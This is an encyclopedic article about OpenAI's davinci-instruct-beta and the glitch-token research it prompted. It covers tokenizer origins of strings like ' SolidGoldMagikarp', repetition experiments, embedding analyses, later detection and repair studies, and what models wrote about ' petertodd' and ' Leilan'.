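# davinci-instruct-beta, the GPT-3 model of the glitch-token studies

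## The model, its vocabulary and how the researchers came to use it

davinci-instruct-beta was a large language model from the American company OpenAI, a version of its GPT-3 tuned to follow written instructions. OpenAI offered it from 2021 through its API, the interface by which outside programs send text to a model and get text back, and shut it down with the other GPT-3 models on 4 January 2024. Its reputation rests mostly on a fault. In January 2023 Jessica Rumbelow and Matthew Watkins, then in a training programme for AI safety researchers, found that it could not repeat certain entries of its own vocabulary, such as ' SolidGoldMagikarp'. Requests to repeat them brought insults, evasions or unrelated words. Such entries now go by the name of glitch tokens. Watkins went on to study what davinci-instruct-beta and two sibling models wrote about two of them, ' petertodd' and ' Leilan'.

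### Training and siblings

GPT-3 came out in 2020 in four sizes, the largest of which was davinci, with 175 billion parameters. It was a base model, meaning that OpenAI had trained it only to predict the next piece of text in a large body of mostly internet writing. People could coax it into doing a task, but its training did not distinguish instructions from other text. Given a request to repeat a word, it might produce the word or another request of the same kind.

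OpenAI's first remedy was supervised fine-tuning, in which people write good answers to instructions and the model is trained further on these examples so that it gives similar answers. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) explains that customers seldom sent instructions to the plain GPT-3 models, so OpenAI's contractors had to write them. They wrote arbitrary tasks, instructions followed by several worked examples, and tasks based on what people on the API's waiting list had said they wanted to do. OpenAI then trained an early "InstructGPT" model on a subset of the contractors' demonstrations and deployed it on the API. OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022) dates that deployment to January 2021.

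Neither document uses the name davinci-instruct-beta, but the identification is fairly safe. It was the first instruction-following GPT-3 that OpenAI launched, and *The GPT-3 Family*, a list of models on the website LifeArchitect, labels it "SFT", for supervised fine-tuning. "InstructGPT" usually means the later models of the 2022 paper, for which OpenAI added two steps, together called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Contractors ranked several outputs for the same prompt, and a separate reward model learned to predict their rankings. A reinforcement-learning algorithm, PPO, then adjusted the language model to raise its predicted score. davinci-instruct-beta was fine-tuned only on demonstrations, so RLHF cannot explain anything odd in its outputs. OpenAI estimated that even the full procedure took less than 2% of the computation and data of the original training, so most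 of what a model had learned about any given word came from the original training.

The glitch-token studies compare davinci-instruct-beta with base davinci and with two newer models from November 2022, text-davinci-003 and ChatGPT. According to Scale AI's *How Much Better is OpenAI’s Newest GPT-3 Model?*, text-davinci-003 did go through training with a reward model and PPO. Both it and ChatGPT descend from code-davinci-002, a later base model than davinci, according to *Anomalous tokens reveal the original identities of Instruct models* (2023).

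That post tried to use the glitch tokens to work out which base models OpenAI's instruction models came from, on the idea that a tuned model would inherit its odd reactions from its base model. The test gave the tuned model a prompt asking for ' SolidGoldMagikarp', in some cases with the opening of an answer supplied, and recorded the most probable next token. It then checked whether any base model gave that token an unusually high probability. For text-davinci-003, the result pointed clearly to code-davinci-002. The tuned model gave 'dist' a probability of 99.84%, compared with 32.74% for code-davinci-002 and about 0.003% for davinci. The test found no matching base model for davinci-instruct-beta. Its most probable token was 'e', at 22.75%, and every base model, including davinci, gave that token a probability between 0.04% and 0.08%.

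One token after one prompt is weak evidence, and some of the test's matches were narrow. For example, it paired text-ada-001 with ada on a probability of 0.30%, compared with 0.20% for the unrelated davinci. The name davinci-instruct-beta and OpenAI's account of its method still make davinci the most likely parent, though perhaps in a different snapshot from the one on the API. But comparing the two API models does not cleanly isolate the effects of instruction tuning.

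### Tokens, embeddings and temperature

GPT-3 takes in and produces text only as tokens, which are pieces from a fixed vocabulary of 50,257. A separate program, the tokenizer, cuts the input text into these tokens. Many tokens include the space before a word, so ' petertodd' with its leading space is one token, while the same letters without the space are split into several.

The vocabulary comes from a procedure called byte-pair encoding. It starts from single characters (strictly, bytes), counts which two neighbouring pieces occur together most often, merges that pair into a new piece, and repeats. Take a tiny body of text in which "cat" occurs six times, "rat" three times and "cart" twice:

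- The commonest pair is 'a' followed by 't', with nine occurrences, against eight for 'c' followed by 'a'. So 'at' becomes a token.
- Now 'c' followed by 'at' leads, with six occurrences, and 'cat' becomes a token.
- Next comes 'r' followed by 'at', with three, and 'rat' becomes a token.

After three merges the vocabulary holds 'c', 'a', 'r', 't', 'at', 'cat' and 'rat'. The token 'at' is now useless because every "at" in the text is inside "cat" or "rat", which have their own tokens. It stays in the vocabulary because the procedure never deletes tokens. OpenAI built its vocabulary the same way, with 50,000 merges starting from 256 byte values, and added one marker for the end of a text.

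The model reads each token as an embedding, which is a list of numbers. The smallest GPT-2 uses 768 numbers per token, and GPT-J, an open model with the same basic vocabulary, uses 4,096. Each list can be thought of as a position in a space with that many dimensions. The numbers start out random, and training shifts them so that tokens with related meanings tend to end up close together.

At the other end the model computes a score, the logit, for every token that might come next. A formula with one adjustable setting, the temperature T, turns the logits z into probabilities p:

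p_i = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

Suppose there are only two possible tokens, with logits 2 and 1. At T = 1 the first has a probability of 73%. At T = 0.5 this rises to 88%, and at T = 2 it falls to 62%. Raising the temperature shifts probability from the top-scoring token to the others. The formula is undefined at T = 0, so the software takes the top-scoring token each time. The same prompt should then always produce the same completion, which makes temperature 0 the natural setting for an experiment, but prompts containing glitch tokens could produce different completions even at that setting.

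### Where the odd strings came from

OpenAI built this vocabulary for GPT-2, the predecessor of GPT-3, and reused it unchanged for GPT-3. *Anomalous tokens reveal the original identities of Instruct models* gives the explanation that most people thought of first, which is that some strings were common enough in the web text used to build the tokenizer to become tokens, but hardly occurred in the more carefully selected text on which OpenAI trained GPT-3. The result would be an under-trained token, one that the model could receive as input but that had rarely or never appeared in its training. OpenAI has published neither body of text, so outsiders cannot check this explanation simply by counting how often the strings occur in each.

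The researchers also searched the web for the strings, and *SolidGoldMagikarp III* (2023) collects what they found. The most famous group consists of usernames from r/counting, a Reddit forum whose members take turns posting ever larger whole numbers. ' SolidGoldMagikarp', ' TheNitromeFan', ' Smartstocks', ' Adinida' and ' davidjl' all come from the names of regulars there. The last of these users posted as davidjl123, but the vocabulary kept only the letters. *Examples of weird GPT-4 behavior for the string " davidjl"*, by the software developer Simon Willison, puts that user's total on the forum at 163,477 posts. Every post carries its author's name, so a copy of the forum would contain such a name many times, next to little except numbers, and a procedure that counts pairs would treat it like a common word.

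' Leilan' and ' Skydragon' come from the Japanese mobile game *Puzzle & Dragons*. Leilan is a character, a sort of fire dragon and warrior goddess, and Skydragon is the name of a series of dragons. ' Mechdragon', ' Dragonbound' and 'TAMADRA' belong to the same game, as do 'aterasu' and 'uyomi', which are fragments of the names of the Japanese deities Amaterasu and Tsukuyomi. The Japanese for "thirty-one" also seems to come from the game, through a promotional dungeon for the ice-cream chain Baskin-Robbins. *SolidGoldMagikarp III* found these names on the game's own websites and in player statistics. The log files in the collection belong to other games, such as Minecraft (' ForgeModLoader') and Rocket League ('PsyNetMessage'). Another batch, the longest of which is 'BuyableInstoreAndOnline', came from the page code of online shops.

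The string ' petertodd' almost certainly comes from the Bitcoin developer Peter Todd, who runs the website petertodd.org and uses the name "petertodd" on Reddit and the code-sharing site GitHub. Another token, ' gmaxwell', matches the GitHub name of Greg Maxwell, also a Bitcoin developer. Maxwell suggested how the two names might have entered the vocabulary, but other commenters disputed his explanation, and nobody has settled the question. The text the models later generated after ' petertodd' carries no information about Todd himself.

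These origins are more reliable for some tokens than for others. A web search shows where a string occurs today, but OpenAI may have picked it up somewhere else. That hardly matters for a name as unusual as ' SolidGoldMagikarp', but it does for 'largeDownload', which appears on many academic websites. The search for '?????-?????-' returned nothing.

Some tokens are leftovers, like 'at' in the example above, and can be explained without any missing text. *SolidGoldMagikarp III* concluded that ' practition' would probably remain a mystery. But the tokenizer had little use for ' practition' once ' practitioner' and ' practitioners' were added to the vocabulary, much later. The token appears only 13 times in OpenWebText, a public imitation of GPT-2's training text, mostly in misspellings and words broken across lines. The same process produced the tokens made of garbled 'ÃÂ' characters, which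 come in lengths of 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32, each formed by merging two copies of the one before. So even a string that was common in the training text could leave behind tokens that almost never appeared when the model was trained.

### The discovery and the choice of model

Rumbelow and Watkins came across all this by accident. At SERI-MATS, a training programme, they were developing a way to search automatically for prompts that would make a model produce a chosen completion. The search moved through the space of embeddings in small steps, with a correction to keep it near real tokens, and it depended on related tokens lying close together. To see how far this was true, they used k-means clustering, which places a chosen number of centres among the embeddings, assigns every token to its nearest centre, moves each centre to the average of its tokens, and repeats until the groups stop changing.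 *SolidGoldMagikarp II* (Rumbelow and Watkins, 2023) explains that they worked with GPT-2 and GPT-J because OpenAI had not released GPT-3's embeddings.

Most clusters made sense. The researchers then looked up the token nearest to the centre of each, expecting it to be typical of the group. Instead, the same few tokens kept appearing across runs and unrelated clusters: ' SolidGoldMagikarp', ' TheNitromeFan', 'cloneembedreportprint'. Often the nearest token did not belong to the cluster. In GPT-J and the smallest GPT-2, many of these tokens were close to the centroid, the average of all the embeddings.

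At first the researchers found little about the strings on the web, so they asked ChatGPT. It treated ' SolidGoldMagikarp' as the word "distribute". Over many attempts, it reliably repeated ' TheNitromeFan' as "182" and ' guiActiveUn' as " reception". With most of the other strange tokens, it stopped after the opening quotation mark.

Rumbelow and Watkins did the systematic search, but other people had also noticed at least one of the tokens. The first report appeared on the forum LessWrong, whose index *Glitch Tokens* dates it to 5 February 2023. By 2 February, people on Twitter were already sharing ' SolidGoldMagikarp' as a favourite token, and one of them had suggested, as a fun exercise, trying to get GPT-3 to repeat it. It is unclear how long they had known about it.

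ChatGPT was poorly suited to such a search because users could not set its temperature and OpenAI kept changing it without explanation. Within a few weeks, its response when asked to repeat ' Smartstocks' went from "Followers" to "406" and then to no answer. A model on the API allowed temperature 0 and automated prompting, and a model with a fixed name seemed less likely to change, though that assumption failed later in 2023. Base models were unsuitable because they had no instruction training. GPT-2 and GPT-J almost never repeated a string when Rumbelow and Watkins asked them to, so a failure was little evidence about the token.

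That left the instruction-tuned GPT-3 models, and the researchers chose davinci-instruct-beta, which they assumed was the most capable of such a simple task. Rumbelow and Watkins call it the most obvious candidate, though they note that users of OpenAI's website had to click "Show more models" to find it. The assumption is doubtful, because OpenAI had made updated versions of InstructGPT the default models on its API a year before, and text-davinci-003 was available there with the same controls. The choice had little effect on whether a token was found to be faulty, since ChatGPT failed on the same strings, but it greatly changed what the failures looked like. ChatGPT mostly stalled or gave one wrong word, and much of the strangeness that made glitch tokens famous came from davinci-instruct-beta.

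## Asking the model to repeat every token, and why some failed

By mid-January 2023 the researchers had found a few dozen suspicious strings. *SolidGoldMagikarp (plus, prompt generation)* (Rumbelow and Watkins, 2023) describes how they then tested the whole vocabulary to find the rest. They put each of the 50,257 tokens into a prompt like "Please repeat the string '...' back to me" and sent it to davinci-instruct-beta at temperature 0. A program compared each completion with its token, ignoring quotation marks and capitalization, and also accepted completions that spelled the token out correctly with hyphens. This cleared all but a few thousand tokens.

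In the second round, the researchers gave ChatGPT the remaining tokens in lists of 50, asked it to repeat each list as accurately as possible, and removed the tokens it repeated correctly. That left 374 tokens, which they sorted by hand into about 133 "truly weird" and 241 "merely confused" ones. Most of the "merely confused" tokens are pieces of words that seldom stand alone. ChatGPT repeated 'bsite' as "website" and 'ignty' as "sovereignty", though it could easily write the same letters as part of a longer word. The "truly weird" tokens made ChatGPT stall or write something unrelated, or made davinci-instruct-beta produce something insulting, sinister or bizarre. Later additions brought the "truly weird" list to 141.

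These counts are rough. The 374 includes only tokens that both models failed on, so it does not show how often davinci-instruct-beta failed on its own. Sorting tokens into the two groups was also a matter of judgement. ' Leilan' was first listed among the "merely confused" tokens and now appears on both lists. Of the 141, 24 are control characters that do not print. At least one entry looks like a mistake, since a reader found that ChatGPT had no trouble repeating or translating '天', the Chinese character for "sky". Rumbelow and Watkins offered the list as a starting point.

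### How the model failed

The researchers then tried the strange tokens in twelve wordings of the request. Five kinds of failure came up often:

| Kind of failure | Token in the prompt | Completion |
|---|---|---|
| Evasion | 'StreamerBot' | "I don't know what you're talking about" |
| Insult | '?????-?????-' | "You're a fucking idiot." |
| Another word | ' DevOnline' | "dog" |
| Another glitch token | 'EStreamFrame' | "The string is 'SpaceEngineers'." |
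| Spelling out | 'SpaceEngineers' | "S-I-N-G-U-R-I-D" |

The best-known failure, answering "distribute" when asked to repeat ' SolidGoldMagikarp', is typical of ChatGPT and text-davinci-003. Instruction-tuned models from before the GPT-3.5 generation reacted to that token quite differently, according to a Twitter thread, *What are some of your favourite language model tokens?* (2023).

Some wrong answers recurred. Rumbelow and Watkins estimated that about 15% of many thousands of completions contained ' newcom', an ordinary token that the models could repeat on request. 'slaught', 'senal' and ' volunte' also recurred, though much less often. All four are fragments, presumably of "newcomer", "slaughter", "arsenal" and "volunteer". GPT-2 and GPT-J showed no such bias toward ' newcom', and nobody has explained the bias.

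Some answers were half correct because the tokenizer had split the requested string. When asked to repeat ' TPPStreamerBot', the model answered "TPP practition". The vocabulary contains 'TPPStreamerBot' only without the leading space, so the tokenizer must have split the version in the prompt into at least two tokens. The model probably processed "TPP" normally and failed on the rest.

Small changes in a prompt's wording could change the output completely. For 'GoldMagikarp', a prompt beginning "Could you please" produced "You said 'slaught'", while one beginning "Can you please" produced "You said 'senal'". Changing single quotation marks to double ones could have a similar effect. Other tokens were stable, such as ' Dragonbound', which produced "Deity" in all twelve wordings.

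This sensitivity led to the most famous completion, which Watkins describes in *The ‘ petertodd’ phenomenon* (2023). To see how far the effect went, he made the request less polite by adding a word at the end: "Please repeat the string ' petertodd' back to me immediately!" He happened to have reached ' petertodd' in his list. Earlier prompts had already drawn spelled-out nonsense from that token, such as "N-U-T-M-A-N". This time the model spelled out "NOTHING IS FAIR IN THIS WORLD OF MADNESS!" Watkins searched for the sentence on Google and found no source.

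This incident is poor evidence that the model reacted to rudeness, partly because Watkins had left the "Please" in the prompt, which he noticed only later. In *‘ petertodd’’s last stand* (2024) he reports that the same prompt, still at temperature 0, produced the sentence only about half the time. Otherwise the model wrote an "N" followed by an endless row of hyphens and small n's. The polite prompts had also led to words beginning with N. The model chooses each token based on the ones it has already written, so a small difference after the first letter can change the rest of the completion. The new prompt produced nothing remarkable with any other glitch token.

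### Is the string at fault, or the token?

Rumbelow and Watkins tested whether strings like 'EStreamFrame' are simply hard to copy, using GPT-J and two sizes of GPT-2. These models had no instruction training, so the prompt showed three examples of a string followed by its copy, then the string to be tested. GPT-J copied all 100 English words and all 100 nonsense strings of letters and digits in the control groups, but only 17 of 85 glitch tokens. GPT-2 small, the smallest GPT-2, copied 18 glitch tokens, and GPT-2 XL, the largest, copied 43. Both copied more than 80% of each control group.

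The tokenizer splits a nonsense string into several familiar tokens, which the model can copy one after another. A glitch token, by contrast, reaches the model as a single unit without its letters, so the model can spell it out only if it learned in training what that unit stands for.

This fits the under-training explanation, which also makes some of the evasions easier to understand. If the token carries almost no information, the prompt is close to a request to repeat nothing, and "I can't hear you" is a natural continuation. A reader's experiments with ChatGPT are consistent with this. When asked to repeat "2+5=ertodd", where 'ertodd' is another glitch token, ChatGPT answered "2+5=7", as if there were a blank to fill in.

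An under-trained token may still have appeared in the training data. Another reader asked text-davinci-003 for words associated with each glitch token. For ' gmaxwell' it listed "Cryptocurrency", "Blockchain" and "Bitcoin", which is correct for the Bitcoin developer Greg Maxwell. The training data for some model in that family must have included the name in use. text-davinci-003 descends from a different base model than davinci, so davinci's training data may not have included it.

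### Distance from the centroid

If training had hardly touched these tokens, their embeddings might show it, and the first sign seemed to be their closeness to the centroid. In GPT-J, the average token lies 1.003 from the centroid, while ' attRot' lies 0.062 away and ' SolidGoldMagikarp' 0.063. Dozens of other glitch tokens lie at nearly the same distance. One would expect this if they had all started in about the same place and never moved.

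The pattern does not hold in the other two models. In GPT-2 XL, the average distance from the centroid is 1.84. The nearest tokens, at about 1.1, are common ones such as ' It' and ' That', while many glitch tokens are among the farthest, at about 3.3. In GPT-2 small, where the average is 3.39, glitch tokens are among both the nearest and the farthest. ' externalToEVA' is the nearest token of all, at 1.53, and 'inventoryQuantity' is among the farthest, at 5.23.

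Individual glitch tokens are also not consistently close to the centroid. ' gmaxwell' lies 3.26 from it in GPT-2 small, which is close to the average distance. ' petertodd' is the 74th nearest token to the centroid in GPT-J but lies at an ordinary distance in both GPT-2 models. Watkins pointed out that some very common tokens are as close to the centroid as the glitch tokens, and concluded that closeness could not cause the glitches. That seems right, but it does not rule against under-training as the cause, because an under-trained token need not end up near the centroid in every model.

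### Reading a token and writing it

Neel Nanda, who studies the inner workings of language models, explained why the model failed to repeat some tokens in a comment on the original post. A model uses an embedding to read a token and a second list of numbers, the output weights, to write it. The output weights determine the token's logit. Training affects the embedding and the output weights very differently.

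Suppose that h is the list of numbers the model has computed by the last step, and u_i is the output weights of token i. Leaving aside a constant that some models add, the logit is

z_i = u_i · h

that is, the products of matching numbers, added up. Training adjusts the model to make the correct next token more probable. The slope of the training error with respect to z_i is p_i − 1 if token i is correct and p_i if it is not, where p_i is the probability the model gave it. So every training step lowers the logit of every wrong token, at least slightly. A token that is never correct only ever gets pushed down, and the model learns very thoroughly not to write it.

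A token's embedding affects the model's predictions only when the token occurs in the input. If the token never occurs there during training, its embedding stays near its random starting values, or shrinks towards zero if the training procedure includes weight decay, a small continual pull on the weights towards zero. The rest of the model has therefore not been trained to process that embedding.

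GPT-2 uses the same list of embeddings to read tokens and to write them. A glitch token's embedding in GPT-2 therefore mostly reflects training never to write that token, which may push the embedding far from the centroid or close to it. GPT-J uses separate lists for reading and writing, so its embeddings for unseen tokens could stay where they started. Nanda had heard from someone who worked on GPT-3 that it also used separate lists, and warned that the clusters found in GPT-2 probably would not carry over.

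Sharing weights may also help a model copy a rare token, since the embedding then receives at least some training. One reader suggested that this is why GPT-2 XL copied many more glitch tokens than the larger GPT-J. But GPT-2 small also shares its weights and did no better than GPT-J.

Nanda's account doesn't fully explain the glitch tokens in GPT-J. Embeddings that had stayed near small random values around zero should lie near the origin, the point where all the numbers are zero. But the glitch tokens are clustered around the centroid, which Watkins places about 1.7 from the origin. Something must have shifted all the embeddings together, including the unused ones.

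### Tokens that cannot win

Another comment looked at the output weights alone. The obvious way to make a model write a token is to point h in the same direction as that token's output weights. The commenter checked whether this would give each token in GPT-2 small the highest logit. For a number of glitch tokens, including ' externalTo', 'reportprint' and ' TheNitrome', a different token scored higher, usually ' pione'. The commenter thought that something like this explained "distribute" and predicted that GPT-2 small would write "pioneer" or something close to it. The model did fail to write the tokens, but it did not write ' pione' either.

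A token's output weights can even make it impossible for the model to write that token at temperature 0. Suppose they are exactly halfway between those of two other tokens. Then for any h, the token's logit is the average of the other two logits, so it can't be larger than both. Similarly, if a token is in the interior of the cloud formed by all the others, its logit can never be larger than all of theirs. *Explaining SolidGoldMagikarp by looking at it from random directions* (2023) conjectured that the glitch tokens are inside this cloud.

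*A mechanistic explanation for SolidGoldMagikarp-like tokens* (2023) tested the idea on GPT-2. It distinguished "hard to speak" tokens, for which the obvious direction fails but another works, from "unspeakable" ones, for which no direction works. According to a notice now at the top, the code has a bug, and there are probably more hard-to-speak tokens and fewer unspeakable ones than the text reports. The distinction is still usable, but the bug makes the paper's counts unreliable enough that they can't be used.

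Neither problem is enough to explain why davinci-instruct-beta failed. A model that cannot write 'SpaceEngineers' as one token can still write it in pieces, such as "Space" and "Engineers". The model may have written one glitch token this way when asked for another. To copy a string in pieces, it needs to have learned the spelling of the token in the prompt, so the embedding must be at least part of the cause.

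### Checking against training data

Earlier evidence came from a handful of models and a hand-made list. In *Fishing for Magikarp*, Land and Bartolo (2024) used reasoning like Nanda's to build an automatic search. They first set aside tokens that no text can produce and tokens that are only part of a character, then ranked the rest by how under-trained they looked. For models with separate input and output weights, they mostly used the length of the embedding, since unused embeddings tend to stay small. For models with shared weights, they averaged the output weights of some tokens known to be unused and measured how closely each token's weights matched the direction of that average. Finally, they tested the top 2% with prompts that make the model very likely to repeat a token. They counted a token as confirmed if the model gave it a probability below 1% on every prompt.

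Land and Bartolo could check the ranking on OLMo, an open model whose training data is public. The ranking closely followed how often each token had occurred in training. When they ran the repetition prompts on nearly the whole OLMo vocabulary, 191 of 49,575 tokens failed, and 175 of those were in the top 2% of the ranking. This is the most direct evidence for the under-training explanation, because it connects the embeddings, the failures and the training counts in a single model.

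All the open models they examined had such tokens, typically 0.1% to 1% of the vocabulary. The differences between models are instructive:

| Model | Tokenizer | Confirmed / tested |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | its own | 67 / 999 |
| GPT-J | from GPT-2 | 200 / 999 |
| GPT-NeoX | its own, built from the model's training data | 10 / 993 |
| OLMo v1.7 | from GPT-NeoX | 178 / 993 |

OLMo reused GPT-NeoX's tokenizer but was trained on different text, and it has many under-trained tokens, while GPT-NeoX has very few. Similarly, GPT-J reused GPT-2's tokenizer but was trained on different text, and it has more under-trained tokens than GPT-2. For example, ' SolidGoldMagikarp' was confirmed as under-trained in GPT-J but not in GPT-2. GPT-3 also reused GPT-2's tokenizer, so one would expect it to have more glitch tokens than GPT-2.

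### Later searches and repairs

Other groups looked for glitch tokens with less reliance on the length of embeddings. Li et al. (2024), in *Glitch Tokens in Large Language Models*, collected 7,895 of them and built a detector that looks for clusters in the space of embeddings. Wu, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *GlitchMiner*, used the model's uncertainty instead. Their measure is entropy:

H = −Σ_i p_i log p_i

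One search for glitch tokens uses entropy, which is high when the model spreads its probability over many possible next tokens. The search starts from one token, estimates the entropy of its neighbours, tests the most promising ones and moves on from there. A token counts as a glitch token only if the model fails to repeat it in three different prompts. On ten open models, the first 1,000 tokens tested included 612 glitch tokens on average, about 10% more than the best earlier method found. This gives some support to Rumbelow and Watkins's guess that these tokens leave the model with several almost equally likely continuations, which they thought could be why completions varied even at temperature 0.

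The under-training explanation was standard enough for *Check Your LLM's Secret Dictionary!* (2026) to use it as a contrast. The paper distinguished glitch tokens, which it attributed to too few occurrences in the training text, from objectionable groups of words in a Qwen model's vocabulary, which it attributed to too many.

The newest work, *GlitchPatch* (Tang, Qi and colleagues, 2026), repairs glitch tokens and provides a test that the 2023 studies lacked. It leaves the model and the text unchanged, but replaces each glitch token with a sequence of ordinary tokens that spells the same letters. In one example, a model that read "fortawesome", the name of an icon library, as one token described a game about building forts. After the substitution, it described the library. Across ten open models, this repaired 85% of the glitch tokens. Since the letters stayed the same, the fault must have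 been in how the model handled the single token.

The number of glitch tokens depends on the definition. Tang and colleagues also count tokens that the model misspells or whose letters it miscounts, which puts 12% to 20% of each vocabulary in that category. Many of those tokens are probably common enough in training, but models are bad at counting letters. When only tokens that the model fails to repeat are counted, the method still repaired 82% of them. Tang and colleagues also cite reports of glitch tokens in two current systems, GPT-6 and Claude Opus 5.

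Nobody outside OpenAI has been able to run the weight-based checks on davinci-instruct-beta, because OpenAI never published GPT-3's embeddings. The case for under-training in this model therefore rests on its behavior and on analogy with open models. The closest analogy is GPT-J, which has the same basic vocabulary and, if Nanda's information is right, the same separation of input and output weights. The case is strong for ' SolidGoldMagikarp' but weaker for a name like ' gmaxwell', which at least one related model could identify correctly. Watkins accepted that this kind of theory might explain why ' petertodd' caused erratic output, but doubted that it could explain why the output was so often dark.

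## What the models wrote about ' petertodd' and ' Leilan'

To explore the dark output, Watkins went beyond repetition tests and asked the models to write about ‘ petertodd’. *The ‘ petertodd’ phenomenon*, from April 2023, collects the poems, tales and word associations he got from davinci-instruct-beta, text-davinci-003 and base davinci. He typically ran each prompt 250 times at temperature 0.7 and published the logs.

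The three GPT-3 models differed a great deal in what they wrote, and later retellings can attribute text to the wrong one. Prideaux (2025), in *Glitchcraft*, credits ChatGPT with creating an evil wizard called petertodd and a nurturing goddess called Leilan, but the villain comes mostly from davinci-instruct-beta and davinci, and the goddess appears in the output of all three models.

### Villains, dark poems and tales of conquest

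davinci-instruct-beta often wrote as if the prompt had contained some other word. When Watkins asked "So what's the deal with" ' petertodd', the commonest replacements were "tyrant", "antagonist", "entitlement" and "neoliberalism". A more neutral question, "What can you tell me about the string", led to "nanometre", "neutrino", "midnight" and other words with little in common except that many began with n. So the hostile theme depended partly on the wording, perhaps because people mostly ask what the deal is with things that annoy them.

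Watkins then asked which character from a given work was most closely related to ' petertodd'. The prompt presented a chat with a friendly AI assistant and supplied the start of the answer, so that davinci-instruct-beta only had to add a name. These were the three most frequent answers in some of the 250-completion runs:

| Setting | Most frequent answers |
|---|---|
| The Bible | Satan 75, Judas Iscariot 22, the Devil 15 |
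| *The Lord of the Rings* | Sauron 78, Gollum 71, the Balrog 20 |
| Harry Potter | Voldemort 89, Albus Dumbledore 25, Severus Snape 22 |
| *Doctor Who* | The Master 151, the Doctor 55, Daleks 17 |
| Comic books | Ultron 53, Galactus 18, Doctor Doom 14 |
| Hindu deities | Shiva 58, Vishnu 48, Brahma 41 |
| Tarot cards | The Tower 142, the Devil 35, the Fool 19 |

The Tower traditionally stands for sudden, violent upheaval, and Ultron is a malevolent robot from Marvel comics. The preference for villains is clearest where a story has one obvious villain. It is hard to see among the Hindu deities, because the three answers are three of the best-known gods.

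Satan and Sauron are also famous, and a model might give famous names for any unfamiliar string. Fame can't fully explain the answers, because Jesus, Frodo and Harry Potter are missing from the names Watkins lists. But he gives no control counts for these questions, such as the answers for an invented name or another glitch token. The closest thing to a control is text-davinci-003, which got similar prompts and tended to name the priest Melchizedek, Snape, the robot C-3PO and the Hermit card, so the question doesn't make every model name a villain. davinci-instruct-beta could still have tended to name villains regardless of whether the prompt contained ' petertodd'.

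Watkins asked davinci-instruct-beta for a poem about ' petertodd', with and without quotation marks, and got verse about nuclear war, parasites, rotting flesh and despair. One poem describes someone "Nastier than a rattlesnake / With a heart as cold as ice". Far fewer were cheerful, and others rambled or dealt with cryptocurrency. He chose the poems he quoted, but he also archived 400 unselected ones. He did not count how many were dark or compare them with the same model's poems about an ordinary name.

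He reported that in almost 20% of 250 completions of "This is the tale of petertodd and", davinci-instruct-beta wrote about a quest to rule, conquer or destroy the world or the universe. That is a high rate, but the prompt reads like the opening of a fantasy story, where such quests are common. Base davinci produced similar themes from the same prompt, except that at temperature 0 its ' petertodd' was saving the world.

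Some of the most disturbing texts are from base davinci. These include many of the folk tales in which ' petertodd' meets an animal, and a series of rants that began with Watkins asking what astronomical object ' petertodd' would be. The completion described it as a planet, compared moving it against its will to lifting a hippo with tweezers, and called it a "self-modifying loop". Watkins put those lines into his next prompt, and the completions became reliably malevolent. Because the prompt already described something wilful and uncanny, the rants are poor evidence about the token.

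### ' Leilan' as a goddess

' Leilan' had a gentler effect. davinci-instruct-beta and text-davinci-003 both wrote poems about a goddess of the moon, beauty and love. To compare the models, Watkins ran "Leilan is the archetype of" 500 times in each, again at temperature 0.7, and counted the themes:

| Theme | davinci-instruct-beta | text-davinci-003 | davinci |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goddess | 67% | 93% | 43% |
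| Motherhood | 58% | 66% | 32% |
| Fertility | 16% | 87% | 8% |
| Mesopotamia | 1% | 87% | 6% |
| War | 6% | 26% | 15% |
| Love | 6% | 15% | 5% |
| The Moon | 10% | 8% | 3% |

All three models described Leilan as a mother goddess, but the descriptions of her as a Mesopotamian fertility goddess came almost entirely from text-davinci-003. At temperature 0, that model called her the patron goddess of the ancient city of Uruk, who was actually Inanna, also known as Ishtar. No traditional mythology has a goddess called Leilan. The moon is prominent in the poems but rarely appears in these outputs, which is another sign of how much the prompt matters.

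These counts have no reported control either, and the phrase "the archetype of" already suggests myth. The sound of the name may also have affected the counts. In *′ petertodd’’s last stand*, Watkins notes that when text-davinci-003 was asked for verse about an invented name, it typically praised courage if the name sounded male and beauty if it sounded female.

It is also unclear whether the table tests the glitch token, because the printed prompt begins with "Leilan", without the token's leading space. If Watkins sent it in that form, the tokenizer would probably have split the name into ordinary pieces, and the percentages would describe how the models responded to an unfamiliar name.

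### When ' petertodd' became ' Leilan'

When asked for a poem about ' petertodd', text-davinci-003 usually wrote about something else, most often another glitch token. This substitution, which Watkins calls "transposition" or, later, "deflection", links ' petertodd' and ' Leilan'.

Watkins counted the names in 2,000 poems, generated with a chat prompt in which the assistant's answer already began "Sure, here is a poem about". Of these, 1,042 mentioned ' Leilan', 488 ' Pyrrha', 485 ' Skydragon' and 168 the Japanese moon god ' Tsukuyomi'. Some mentioned more than one of these names, since a poem announced as being about Skydragon might turn out to be about Leilan. Only 12 named ' petertodd', which is 0.6%, not the 6% Watkins gives.

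Base davinci responded differently to the same prompt, rarely writing a poem and typically continuing with a vague subject such as "him", "you" or "the entity you asked for".

Repeating one prompt 2,000 times reveals little about other prompts, so just before the shutdown Watkins combined 96 ways of making the request with 48 kinds of text, from psalms to knock-knock jokes, to get 4,608 prompts. He recorded the five next tokens with the highest logits in text-davinci-003 instead of generating the texts. The API did not provide the other logits, so he converted those five into "quasi-probabilities" as if no other tokens were possible, which overstates each one's probability. When he compared the results with 1,000 actual completions at temperature 1, the true values were generally about half as large.

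' Skydragon' averaged 0.2215 and ' Leilan' 0.2168, with ' Pyrrha' third at 0.1096. The clear lead of ' Leilan' in the poems therefore did not hold across other kinds of request. But ' Leilan' could dominate when it did come first. Its hundred highest values ran from 0.687 to 0.902, compared with 0.504 to 0.615 for ' Skydragon'. The choice also depended on context. A request for a beautiful psalm typically led to ' Leilan', a futuristic blurb to ' Skydragon', and a warning in support of "evil plans for world domination" to ' Ultron'.

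Nanda's point that training keeps lowering the logits of unused tokens could explain why text-davinci-003 seldom wrote ' petertodd', but not why it wrote ' Leilan' so readily. Perhaps the model's training text contained the game names more often. Or the embeddings of these tokens may have been close together, so that the model wrote one name when asked to copy another. Watkins, commenting as mwatkins, similarly reports that several glitch tokens in GPT-J are close to everything, including ' Leilan'.

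Neither idea explains why the substitution ran almost entirely one way. With the right prompt, ' petertodd' could turn into nearly any other glitch token, but Watkins saw none turn into ' petertodd' until July 2023. The exception was a story about 'reportprint' and ' gmaxwell', in which ' petertodd' appeared as a Bitcoin developer. Greg Maxwell and Peter Todd worked on Bitcoin together, so this may have been an ordinary association between their names.

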